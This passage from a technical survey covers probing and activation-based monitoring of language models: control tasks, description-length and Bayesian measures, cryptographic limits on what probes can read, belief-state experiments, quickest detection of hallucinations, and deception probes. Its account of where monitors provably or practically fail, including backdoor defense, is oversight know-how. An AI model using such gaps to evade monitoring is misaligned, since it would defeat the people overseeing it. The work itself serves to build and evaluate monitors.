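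Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although the other tests suggested the reverse. The paper attributes the contradiction to a false assumption behind control tasks, that activations can't encode random labels. Each word has a fixed tag in these tasks, and the activation usually identifies the word, so control accuracy partly measures how easily a probe can read word identity.

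Zhu and Rudzicz tried to settle the dispute by showing that selectivity has nearly the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' comparison when both use cross-entropy. Each error is a difference between two KL terms, and it is small when the probe fits the real task and the control equally well. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlated just as weakly.

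The way a control randomizes labels determines what it can test. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs. If every example has its own independent label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, so the control can detect leaks between training and test data but can't measure a probe's capacity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) instead uses controls that test a specific alternative explanation. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at earlier positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

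Probe capacity is less of a concern in monitoring than in linguistics, because an operator wants to catch harmful cases and doesn't mind if the probe does some of the computation itself. A control that shuffles labels within each topic or position is still useful, because a monitor that relies on topic or position may fail when those change.

### Counting the cost of learning

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort of learning it into one number. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a good probe, each label takes −log₂ p(y|x) bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to send it count too.

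In the variational code, Alice sends the probe as well as the labels. They agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and Alice fits a distribution β to the data. The total cost is

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

The first term is the description length of the weights. It is small if many weights can stay close to the prior or need little precision.

The online code avoids sending weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

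L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations).

For example, take 400 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100 and 200, where the first block takes 1 bit per label. If the loss is 0.2 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, the total is 100 + 20 + 20 = 140 bits. If the loss in the second block is instead 0.9 bits per label, the total is 100 + 90 + 20 = 210 bits. The final loss is the same in both cases, but the property in the second case takes more labels to learn.

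Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task. With a two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the variational code was still longer for them (267 kilobits against 163). The online code gave similar results.

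Each label after the first block adds H(T) − I(T; R) + KL to the code length on average, by the cross-entropy identity, where the KL term is for the probe at that stage. A long code can therefore come from missing information or slow learning, and the shape of the learning curve is the only clue to which.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, follow that curve directly. They imagine an agent that starts with a prior over probes and updates it on a dataset d_N of N examples. Its Bayesian mutual information is

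I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N),

where both terms are the agent's average loss on new cases, first without the activation and then with it. Applying the identity to each term gives

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = I(T; R) + KL₀ − KL₁.

KL₀ is the error in the agent's beliefs about the labels alone, and KL₁ is the error in its beliefs about the labels given the activation. With few examples, KL₁ can be larger than I(T; R) + KL₀, in which case the agent would do better to ignore the activation. Pimentel and Cotterell found this for BERT and two similar models when they had little data on grammatical relations between words, while the simpler fastText vectors already helped. As the number of examples N grows, the measure approaches Shannon information if the agent's class contains the true rule, and V-information otherwise. Pimentel and Cotterell couldn't compute the full Bayesian update,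 so they trained an ordinary regularised network at each N instead.

### Matching the probe to the network

All these measures leave the choice of V to the researcher. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the network component that would use the information. V is then the set of functions the component could compute with some choice of weights.

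They applied this to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Their probe had the form of one attention head, with new weights, and predicted the grammatical tree of a sentence. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its tree and that the probe could extract 28.0 of them, or about 90%, from BERT's best layer. A more constrained probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23. The 31.2 figure is an estimate from a trained network, so the true share that an attention head could extract may differ.

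BERT's existing attention heads did not produce weights resembling grammatical trees. The heads could use this information, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

The methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Strongest available probe | At least how much information does the activation contain? |
| Control task | How well can this kind of probe fit labels that have no meaning? |
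| V-information | How much could the best probe in this class extract, given unlimited data? |
| Description length | How many bits do the labels take, including the cost of learning the rule? |
| Bayesian mutual information | How much does the activation help after N examples? |
| Architectural bottleneck | How much could this part of the network extract? |

### When a small probe exists but training can't find it

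Suppose an activation has 1,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a case is harmful when an odd number of 10 particular coordinates are −1. This is the exclusive-or pattern with ten inputs instead of two. The ten coordinates together determine whether a case is harmful, so the Bayes error is zero, but any nine of them contain no information about the label. A network with about ten ReLU units could count the −1s among the ten and check whether the total is odd. A researcher who doesn't know which ten coordinates matter has 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets to choose from.

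The search is provably infeasible for one large family of training methods. These methods, which Michael Kearns defined in the 1990s, learn only from averages over the data, each accurate to within a margin τ. The useful part of each average is the correlation between the label and a function g that maps the coordinates to values between −1 and 1. Labels for different sets of coordinates are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² sets can have a correlation larger than τ. An answer of zero is within the margin for every other set, so one query rules out at most 1/τ² sets. A method needs roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁷ queries when τ = 0.001, an accuracy that takes about a million examples.

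Gradient descent on large batches is close to this model because each step uses an average over many examples. But the proof doesn't cover Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as a linear equation modulo 2 in 1,000 unknowns and finds the ten positions from slightly more than 1,000 examples. Elimination fails if some labels are randomly wrong. With such errors, every known method for learning parities that may involve any number of coordinates takes more than polynomial time, and cryptographers conjecture that no efficient method exists.

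V-information doesn't reflect this difficulty. If V is the class of small networks, it contains the right network, so V-information is a full bit. Bayesian mutual information and description length would reflect the difficulty, because they depend on what training finds.

Pseudorandom functions extend the problem to all efficient training methods. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses, even if it can choose the inputs. Suppose the labels are the function's outputs on the activations. If an efficient training method produced a probe with 51% accuracy on new activations, an attacker could use the method to distinguish the outputs from coin tosses. The attacker would train a probe on some outputs and test it on others, where its expected accuracy on coin tosses would be 50%. This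 proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which is equivalent to assuming that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

Limited computing power can also raise the number of examples a probe needs. Suppose harmless activations have independent noise of variance 1 in 4,096 coordinates, and harmful ones have the same mean but twice the variance along one direction that involves only 30 coordinates. Once a researcher knows the direction, squaring the activation's component along it gives the best detector. Finding the direction is a sparse principal component analysis problem. Ignoring constant factors, searching all sets of 30 coordinates needs about 30 × ln 4,096 ≈ 250 harmful examples, but there are about 10⁷⁶ sets. The known efficient methods need about 30² = 900 harmful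 examples.

In 2013, Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet connected this gap to another problem, planted clique. In that problem, each pair of nodes in a graph is linked with probability ½, and the task is to decide whether someone has added a group whose members are all linked to each other. Among a million nodes, fully linked groups much larger than 40 almost never arise by chance, so a planted group of 100 is detectable in principle, but known efficient methods need a group of about 1,000. They proved that, for a somewhat broader version of the sparse problem, an efficient method that closed the gap would also solve cases of planted clique that researchers believe, but have not proved, to be infeasible.

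### When no efficient probe exists

In the examples above, someone who knew the positions, the key or the direction could build a good probe. With a one-way function, there may be no efficient probe to build. Suppose a layer receives z and outputs h(z), where h is one-way and never gives two inputs the same output. The output determines z, so it contains full information about every bit of z. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed in 1989 how to turn any one-way function into one that hides a particular bit of its input, so that no efficient algorithm can predict the bit from the output noticeably better than chance. If h is built this way, V-information about that bit is close to zero, even if V contains every efficient algorithm. Xu and colleagues note that predicting h(z) from z is easy, while the reverse is infeasible. A probe one layer earlier could easily read the bit from z.

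Paul Christiano and colleagues studied the related problem of defending against backdoors in 2024. In their setting, an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving it the same on almost all other inputs. A defender who has the changed function must recognise the trigger when it arrives. They proved that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but that the converse is false. Under cryptographic assumptions, the class of polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defence.

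### Worst cases and trained networks

These results show that a hidden state can be unreadable, but not that ordinary training produces one. Each result relies on labels or a function chosen to defeat the reader. A network instead acquires its internal states through gradient descent, which has trouble with the same hard problems.

Computing the parity of many raw bits is hard for a probe, but reading it is easy if a network has already computed it and stored the answer in an accessible form. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that had learned to compute the parity of a sequence. The probes read the parity with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%.

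More generally, if a network's later layers use a property to choose an output, they must be able to extract it, so a probe with the same architecture as those layers and suitable weights could extract it too. However, the later layers may take many steps to extract it, which a linear probe on one activation can't imitate. A probe trained from scratch also may not find weights that the network reached through far more training.

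The argument doesn't apply to properties the network never computes. Suppose a prompt contains a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and the label is the last digit of the smaller prime. Any activation that preserves the number contains full information about the label. But as far as anyone knows, no efficient probe can read the label, because no known method can factor such a number in practice or extract this kind of information about its factors. A monitor for subtle errors in code or mathematics could have a milder form of the same problem if the network has not detected the error.

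## Experiments in which the optimal answer is known

A probe with an AUC of 0.8 might match the best possible monitor or fall far short of it. With ordinary text we can't tell which, because nobody knows the distributions that define the best monitor. If the text is generated from a known random process, an experimenter can compute the exact probability of each hidden state given the tokens the network saw, and score the probe against it. Hai and Li's synthetic tests did this for single activations, and the experiments below do it for trained networks.

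### Following a hidden state

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. For example, a writer might have two states, harmless and harmful, with a 10% chance of switching between tokens. Each token is either "a" or "b", and the probability of b is 20% in the harmless state and 60% in the harmful state.

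The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Updating it takes two steps. Suppose the probability of the harmful state was 0.75 after the last token. The writer may since have switched, so it is now 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the next token is b, multiply each state's probability by its chance of producing b, which gives 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42 for harmful and 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 for harmless. The new belief is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.06) = 0.875. In general,

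bₜ(j) ∝ P(xₜ | state j) × Σᵢ bₜ₋₁(i)·Tᵢⱼ,

where Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Starting from even odds, the tokens b, b, a give:

| Token | P(harmful) before the token | P(harmful) after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| b | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.67 |

If the writer never switched, the three likelihood ratios would multiply to 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, giving a probability of 0.82. Because the writer may switch, older tokens count for less, and even an endless run of b's would not raise the belief above 0.95. No monitor of these tokens, or of activations computed from them, can do better than a threshold on this belief.

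The belief state also contains all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones. Computing it therefore helps a network that is trained only to predict the next token.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The optimal belief after a sequence of tokens gives a probability for each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that token sequences can reach form a fractal. A linear regression from the last layer's 64-dimensional activations to the exact beliefs reproduced this fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The error fell as the network trained, and a regression fitted on 20% of the data also worked on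 the other 80%.

Their second process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. A linear probe could not recover these beliefs well from any single layer, but it could from the activations of all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So a linear probe on one layer can fail even when the network predicts optimally.

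Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432. Tracking every joint combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. In the trained network, 95% of the variance in activations lay in 11 dimensions. Each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others, and linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five processes. This arrangement suits linear probes because changes in the other variables add little noise to a probe's score.

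Tracking each process separately can also lose information. When the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, beliefs about the five processes became correlated, and separate tracking could not represent the correlations. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions first and expanded only later in training. A probe that fell short of the optimum during that early stage could have done so because the network had dropped part of the answer. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an R² of at least 0.996 for two processes that influence each other, where R² is the share of the variation in the exact beliefs that the regression explains.

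Large language models can also represent belief states without special training. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, prompted six open models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 HMMs. Reading the belief from the best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting the belief in the later layers moved the model's predictions towards those implied by the new belief. In most cases, a linear readout trained to predict the next letter came closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output did, so a monitor can sometimes learn more from a model's activations than from its output.

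### What a high score doesn't show

A high R² does not by itself show that a network has learned to track beliefs. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on four-state HMMs at three levels of difficulty, and linear probes recovered the beliefs with R² values of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. Probes on an untrained network with random weights did about as well. Probes given only the last four tokens did about as well at the easiest level and clearly better at the two harder ones. The belief depends mostly on recent tokens, and the activations of a random network still contain information about those tokens.

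The Mess3 experiment and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) both used shuffled labels as a control, but this can't detect the problem, because a probe on an untrained network would also beat that control. On the other hand, Abdullah X stopped training as soon as the loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum. With longer training, probes might have done better on the trained networks than on the untrained ones.

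The most accurate probe may also read something the network doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) returned to the Mess3 network and compared ordinary regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Ordinary regression had about a fortieth of ridge regression's error, but it relied on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Changing the activations along those directions had almost no effect on the output, while changing them along the ridge probe's directions changed the output almost exactly as the beliefs predicted. As in Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of detection and steering, the best direction for reading a variable was not the best one for changing the output.

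### A variable planted in ordinary text

HMM tokens look nothing like language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to English for which the optimal answer could still be computed exactly. Jerpelea had a teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, write 400,000 short documents, and at each token pushed the model's activations along one of eight directions from a sparse autoencoder. The directions were unrelated to each other and chosen so that their effects would be hard to notice in the text.

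The hidden state is the active direction, one of eight arranged in a ring. At each token it stays the same with probability 95% and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours, so an average stay lasts 20 tokens. The teacher reprocesses the visible text from scratch at every step, so earlier pushes can affect a later token only through the words already written. This makes it possible to compute the exact posterior. The optimal observer runs the teacher eight times per token, once for each direction, and puts the eight probabilities of the actual token into the update formula above.

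Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter student transformer from scratch on this text, without state labels. A ridge regression, fitted on 4,000 new documents and tested on 1,000 more, predicted the optimal observer's posterior from the student's activation at each token. The state with the highest predicted probability counted as the regression's answer.

Two other students served as controls. The first learned from text that the teacher wrote without any pushes. The second learned from text made with the same eight directions and the same average stay in each state, but the state jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability, so there was no ring to learn. All scores below are for documents made with the ring.

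| Reader | States named correctly | R² to the exact posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal observer | 76.2% | 1 |
| Probe on the student | 57.7% | 0.49 |
| Probe on the control without a ring | 52% | 0.41 |
| Random guess | 12.5% | 0 |

The control trained on ordinary text had a low R² but still identified the state more often than chance, because the eight directions are features that occur in ordinary text.

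Even the optimal observer is wrong 23.8% of the time. That is the Bayes error. The student's probe loses another 18.5 points.

### Is the gap in the network or in the probe?

As a control, Jerpelea compared the student with the network that never saw a ring, using only the tokens before each document's first switch. Knowing the ring doesn't help there, and the two scored the same. The student's 5.7-point lead therefore comes from tokens after a switch, where it helps to know that the new state must be a neighbour of the old one.

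A separate analysis supports this without using the posterior probe. Jerpelea averaged the student's activations for each state, using only tokens before the first switch, and looked for a plane in which the eight averages formed a circle. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best. In both controls it ranked near the middle. (Averages over all tokens also form a ring, but that proves little. Just after a switch, the activation still carries traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour.)

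Neither control accounts for the remaining 18.5 points. Some of that loss is probably due to what the student failed to learn. The optimal observer uses the exact effect of each push on the probability of every word in every context, whereas the student had to learn these effects from about 102 million tokens, with a far smaller network than the teacher's.

The probe could also be losing accuracy, though probably not for lack of data, since it fits only 769 weights per state to about a million tokens from 4,000 documents. Its linear form is a more likely cause. Bayesian evidence adds up in logarithms, and converting log-odds into probabilities takes an exponential, which a linear regression can't compute. If the student stores log-odds, a logistic probe on the same layer would fit much better. Jerpelea also probed one layer at a time, which could miss part of a belief, because the exclusive-or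 experiment showed that beliefs can be spread over several layers.

With a simple HMM, an experimenter can skip the probe and compare the network's predictions with the exact ones. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) does this by checking that the uncertainty in a transformer's output rises and falls with the uncertainty in the exact calculation. The same comparison would be hard to interpret for the planted variable, because the student's predictions differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, such as how much English each has learned.

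A better test would train another student of the same size on the same text, with the active state supplied as an extra input. Its predictions under each of the eight states could replace the teacher's in the update formula. If this observer scored around 58%, a network of this size and training can't learn enough about the states to do better, and the probe is probably not the problem. If it scored around 75%, either the original student fails to combine its evidence or the probe fails to read the result. Logistic and small-network probes on all layers of the original student would help distinguish these cases. If their accuracy rose towards 75%, the first probe missed information in the student's activations.

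### Did the network compute the posterior, or did the probe?

But a stronger probe might succeed by doing the inference itself. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for crediting the network with the probe's inference. Their example is a "copycat" network that only copies its inputs to its hidden layer. The inputs determine the posterior, so a strong enough probe can decode it perfectly from the hidden layer, even though the network didn't compute it.

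The proposed remedy, the functional information bottleneck, adds a second probe, trained to reconstruct the network's inputs. If a hidden layer represents only the posterior, the probe for the posterior should succeed and the probe for the inputs should fail, because many different inputs lead to the same posterior. The proposal also allows for a weaker kind of representation, in which the layer keeps other information but a linear probe can read the posterior.

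They applied this to small networks trained on three tasks with exact answers:

- estimating one quantity from two noisy signals of varying reliability
- estimating the sum of two quantities from one noisy signal each
- tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements (the exact solution is the Kalman filter)

In the first two tasks, the networks' estimates were close to optimal and a probe with 512 hidden units decoded the posterior well. But the input probe also worked, in most conditions about as well as it did on the copycat. In the tracking task, the networks discarded some of their past inputs, though much less than a Kalman filter would, and the posterior was harder to decode from them than from the copycat. This was still true when the network had only five hidden units. Training did not consistently make the posterior easier to decode linearly. In the sum task, the gap between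 linear and nonlinear probes was about the same after training as before.

Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that networks trained on such tasks don't generally represent posteriors. But their training did little to encourage networks to represent posteriors, because it rewarded only good point estimates. Next-token prediction, by contrast, rewards correct probabilities. The strict version of the test is also a poor fit for transformers, which have to keep details of earlier tokens available for later ones to attend to. A transformer could compute the posterior exactly and still fail the test because its inputs remain readable.

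The weaker version suits the planted variable better. If a linear probe reached 75% on the student's activations but not on an untrained copy or on the recent tokens, most of the inference would be attributable to the student. If only a large nonlinear probe reached 75%, the information would be present in the activations, but either the student or the probe could have done the inference.

### How quickly evidence adds up

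Part of the optimal observer's error comes from not having seen enough text since the last switch. Jerpelea estimates that each token supplies about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. If this is the average rise in the log-odds of the true state against one rival, moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20 ≈ 3 nats, or between 3/0.1 = 30 and 3/0.05 = 60 tokens. With seven equally likely rivals, reaching 20 to 1 against all seven combined takes ln 140 ≈ 4.9 nats, or about 50 to 100 tokens.

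The average stay in a state lasts 20 tokens, which gives a monitor 1 to 2 nats of evidence, enough for odds of between about 3 to 1 and 7 to 1. About one stay in five lasts at least 30 tokens, and one in twenty lasts at least 60. The state therefore usually changes before any monitor could be confident about it.

These waiting times may be somewhat too long, because the usable evidence is probably stronger than estimated. With roughly Gaussian evidence, even an observer who knew the time of every switch and the state before it would name the current state correctly only about 79% of the time at 0.1 nats per token, and 72% at 0.05 nats. The optimal observer reaches 76.2% without this information.

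Averaging a probe's accuracy over all tokens mixes those just after a switch, where no monitor could do well, with later ones, where a good monitor should. Comparing the probe with the optimal observer at each distance from the switch would show whether the early or the later tokens lower its average.

### Quickest detection

A monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it has to decide when to raise an alarm. This is a problem in the theory of quickest detection. In the standard setup, tokens come from P₀ up to some unknown moment and from P₁ afterwards, and the goal is to raise the alarm soon after the change without too many false alarms before it.

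The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of log likelihood ratios and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log[P₁(xₜ)/P₀(xₜ)]), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h.

In the example with two kinds of token, each b adds log 3 = 1.10 and each a subtracts 0.69. Take the text a, a, b, b, a, b, b and a threshold of 3:

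| Token | a | a | b | b | a | b | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 2.60 | 3.70 |
| Plain sum | −0.69 | −1.39 | −0.29 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.22 | 2.32 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at the seventh token. The plain sum does not, because the two harmless tokens at the start still lower its total. A long harmless opening would delay the plain sum's alarm much further but would have no effect on CUSUM.

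Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that there is a limit to how fast any method can be. If false alarms come on average once every γ tokens, then for large γ the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀),

where D(P₁‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per token after the change. CUSUM reaches this limit. In the example, D is 0.38 nats, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the delay is about 4.6/0.38 = 12 tokens.

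### Catching the start of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes things up. The test set had 2,700 model-written replies, 943 of which contained a passage that human annotators marked as hallucinated. Instead of activations, the detectors received 33 numbers for each token, including text statistics, the probabilities the model gave its words, and the output of a classifier that checks whether one text supports another.

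Nobody knows P₀ and P₁ here, so Itkin estimated them. Treating the 33 numbers as independent Gaussians gave a divergence of 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, this puts the minimum delay at ln 100/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. The detectors were much slower:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUSUM with Gaussian distributions | about 41 tokens | not given |
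| Linear classifier on each token | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees on each token | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |
| Estimated minimum | 1.3 | |

The recurrent network reads the tokens in order and carries a summary forward. CUSUM adds up the network's log-odds in place of the true log likelihood ratio. Of the 19.3 tokens the network saved compared with the linear classifier, Itkin attributes 12.9 to a nonlinear score, which scores individual tokens better, and 4.5 to adding up evidence. The remaining 1.9 could be due to chance.

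All these delays exclude the onsets that the detectors missed. When Itkin counted each miss as the number of tokens left in the reply, the average delay rose to 56–66 tokens, which implies that roughly 75 tokens followed a typical missed onset. If an alarm went off at random once per 100 tokens, those that went off within these 75 tokens would do so about 33 tokens after the onset on average. The linear classifier's delay of 30.8 tokens is hardly better. The false-alarm budget is also lenient, since one alarm per 100 tokens is roughly one per reply, given an average reply of about 120 tokens.

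It's unclear how much of the gap between 11.5 and 1.3 tokens a better detector could close. The slowest detector uses the same Gaussian model that produced the 1.3-token minimum. If the model were accurate, that detector would come close to the minimum, so its 41-token delay is a reason to distrust both the model and the minimum. A second estimate of the divergence, which doesn't assume Gaussians, gave a minimum of 1.6 tokens. But both estimates treat successive tokens as independent evidence, while several of the 33 numbers are running averages that partly repeat information from earlier tokens, so the true minimum is probably higher. Itkin advises treating the estimate as an order of magnitude.

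The planted-variable text would allow a cleaner version of this experiment. The teacher gives the exact probability of every token under each state, so a researcher could run CUSUM once with the true likelihood ratio and once with a probe's score, then measure how many more tokens detection takes with the probe.

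## Experiments on language models: stronger probes and text-only baselines

For real language models, the best possible score on a task such as detecting deception is unknown, so researchers can only compare monitors with one another. Apart from sampling error, any monitor's score on new data is a lower bound on the best score possible from the same observation. If a more flexible probe scores higher than a linear one on the same activations, the linear probe was not optimal.

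Probes can also be compared with monitors that read only the text. If a text monitor outperforms a probe, the text contains information that the activation lacks or the probe fails to extract. If the probe does better on the same input, a better text monitor must exist, because the activation can be computed from the text and the model's weights. These comparisons can raise the lower bound on the best achievable performance, but they give no upper bound below a perfect score.

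### More flexible probes on the same activation

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with small two-hidden-layer networks on telling true answers from false ones. The model read answers supplied by each benchmark, and the probe used the activation at the last token. The experiment covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and four sets of 400 examples. The table gives the range of AUC across the three models, using the best layer for each probe.

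| Test set | Linear probe | Small network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| HaluEval (questions with a supporting passage) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| Simple generated facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

The AUCs of the linear probes and small networks differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and test set. The small networks were 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate on the generated facts, but this difference comes from the linear probe's threshold and isn't a form gap. The linear probe's AUC was at least 0.998, meaning it already ranked nearly every true answer above nearly every false one, so a better threshold would recover almost all of the lost accuracy.

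Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also found little difference between linear probes and small neural networks at detecting deception. Kumar told four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Both kinds of probe had AUCs of at least 0.998.

Kumar also concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, because a probe restricted to the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But every linear probe uses a single direction, its weight vector w, and here a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.998. The test shows only that the direction in which activations vary most is not the one that best separates the classes.

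A polynomial probe lies between a linear probe and a network. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) defines one that starts with a linear probe, w₀ + w·h, and adds a weighted term for every product of two coordinates, then of three, and so on. After training a high-degree polynomial once, an operator can choose how much compute to use by stopping the calculation at any degree. Degree two is enough for the unequal-spread and exclusive-or patterns, while the parity of ten coordinates needs degree ten. Writing out every weight soon becomes impractical, because with 4,096 coordinates the third-degree term alone has 69 billion weights.

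### What equal scores prove

A small network can reproduce a linear probe and can also learn curved boundaries. If it scores no higher than the linear probe, there may be no curved boundary to find, and both probes may be close to optimal. When both score 0.998, they are almost certainly close to optimal on data like the test data, because no probe could score more than 0.002 higher.

It is far from certain that an AUC of 0.91 on TruthfulQA is the best a monitor can achieve. Whether "Berlin" is a true answer to a question about the capital of France depends only on the text, so a monitor with access to every fact would have an AUC of 1, apart from mistakes in the labels. If the activation still identifies the question and the answer, as it very likely does, the best monitor of the activation would also reach 1. Both of Aiersilan's probes would then be about 0.09 below the optimum, probably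 because small probes can't supply facts that the language model doesn't know, and without those facts they can't use the information in the activation to tell whether the answer is true.

A small network may also fail to learn patterns it could represent. Aiersilan trained each probe on about 280 examples, which is few for a network with thousands of inputs. Each test used about 80 examples, so an AUC near 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

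Training settings also affect the comparison. In *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict the size of a language model's error on each next token. Each probe's score was its correlation with that error, controlling for the model's own confidence. Across eight models, small networks trained with matched settings scored 0.016 lower than linear probes on average. Carmichael then tried several settings for the networks, chose the best on one part of the data and measured the result on another. On the seven models with a clear signal, the tuned networks beat the linear probes by 0.002 to 0.067, with the score on GPT-2 rising from 0.293 to 0.339. The first comparison alone would have suggested that small networks offer no gain, though some of the gain could come from the search for good settings rather than from the extra layer.

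### Using more of the model's computation

Changing what a probe reads can also strengthen it. An attention probe reads the activations of all tokens and can pick out a few informative ones that a plain average would obscure with noise. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) note that earlier comparisons found attention probes helpful.

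Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI tested two other methods on a version of GPT-4o, using them to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

- A prompted probe adds a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence. The model processes the longer text, and the probe reads the activation at the last token.
- A sparse-autoencoder probe rewrites each token's activation using a dictionary of about 500,000 entries. It takes each entry's highest value over all tokens and trains on the 1,000 entries that differ most between the classes.

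They compared both with a plain linear probe on the last token and with asking the model for a yes or no. With few training examples, the prompted probe was generally the best of the trained methods. With many examples, the two enhanced probes performed about equally well, and all three probes could outperform the model's own answer. The advantage was largest for wrong factual answers, although the model had to answer without reasoning first.

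The added question contains no information about the passage, but it makes the model compute further and put the result where a linear probe can read it, which increases the usable information. The plain probe was clearly not close to the best monitor of the text. A small network on the same activation might have scored no higher than the plain probe, which would have wrongly suggested that the plain probe was close to the best.

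Combining the methods added little. Sparse-autoencoder probes did not improve noticeably when Tillman and Mossing also prompted the model, and a classifier that used both the prompted probe and the model's own answer did about as well as the better of the two. The methods may have reached the optimum, or they may all have depended on the same knowledge in the model. But the prompted probes kept more of their performance than the sparse-autoencoder probes when the training passages were in English and the test passages were in other languages.

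### Probes against text monitors

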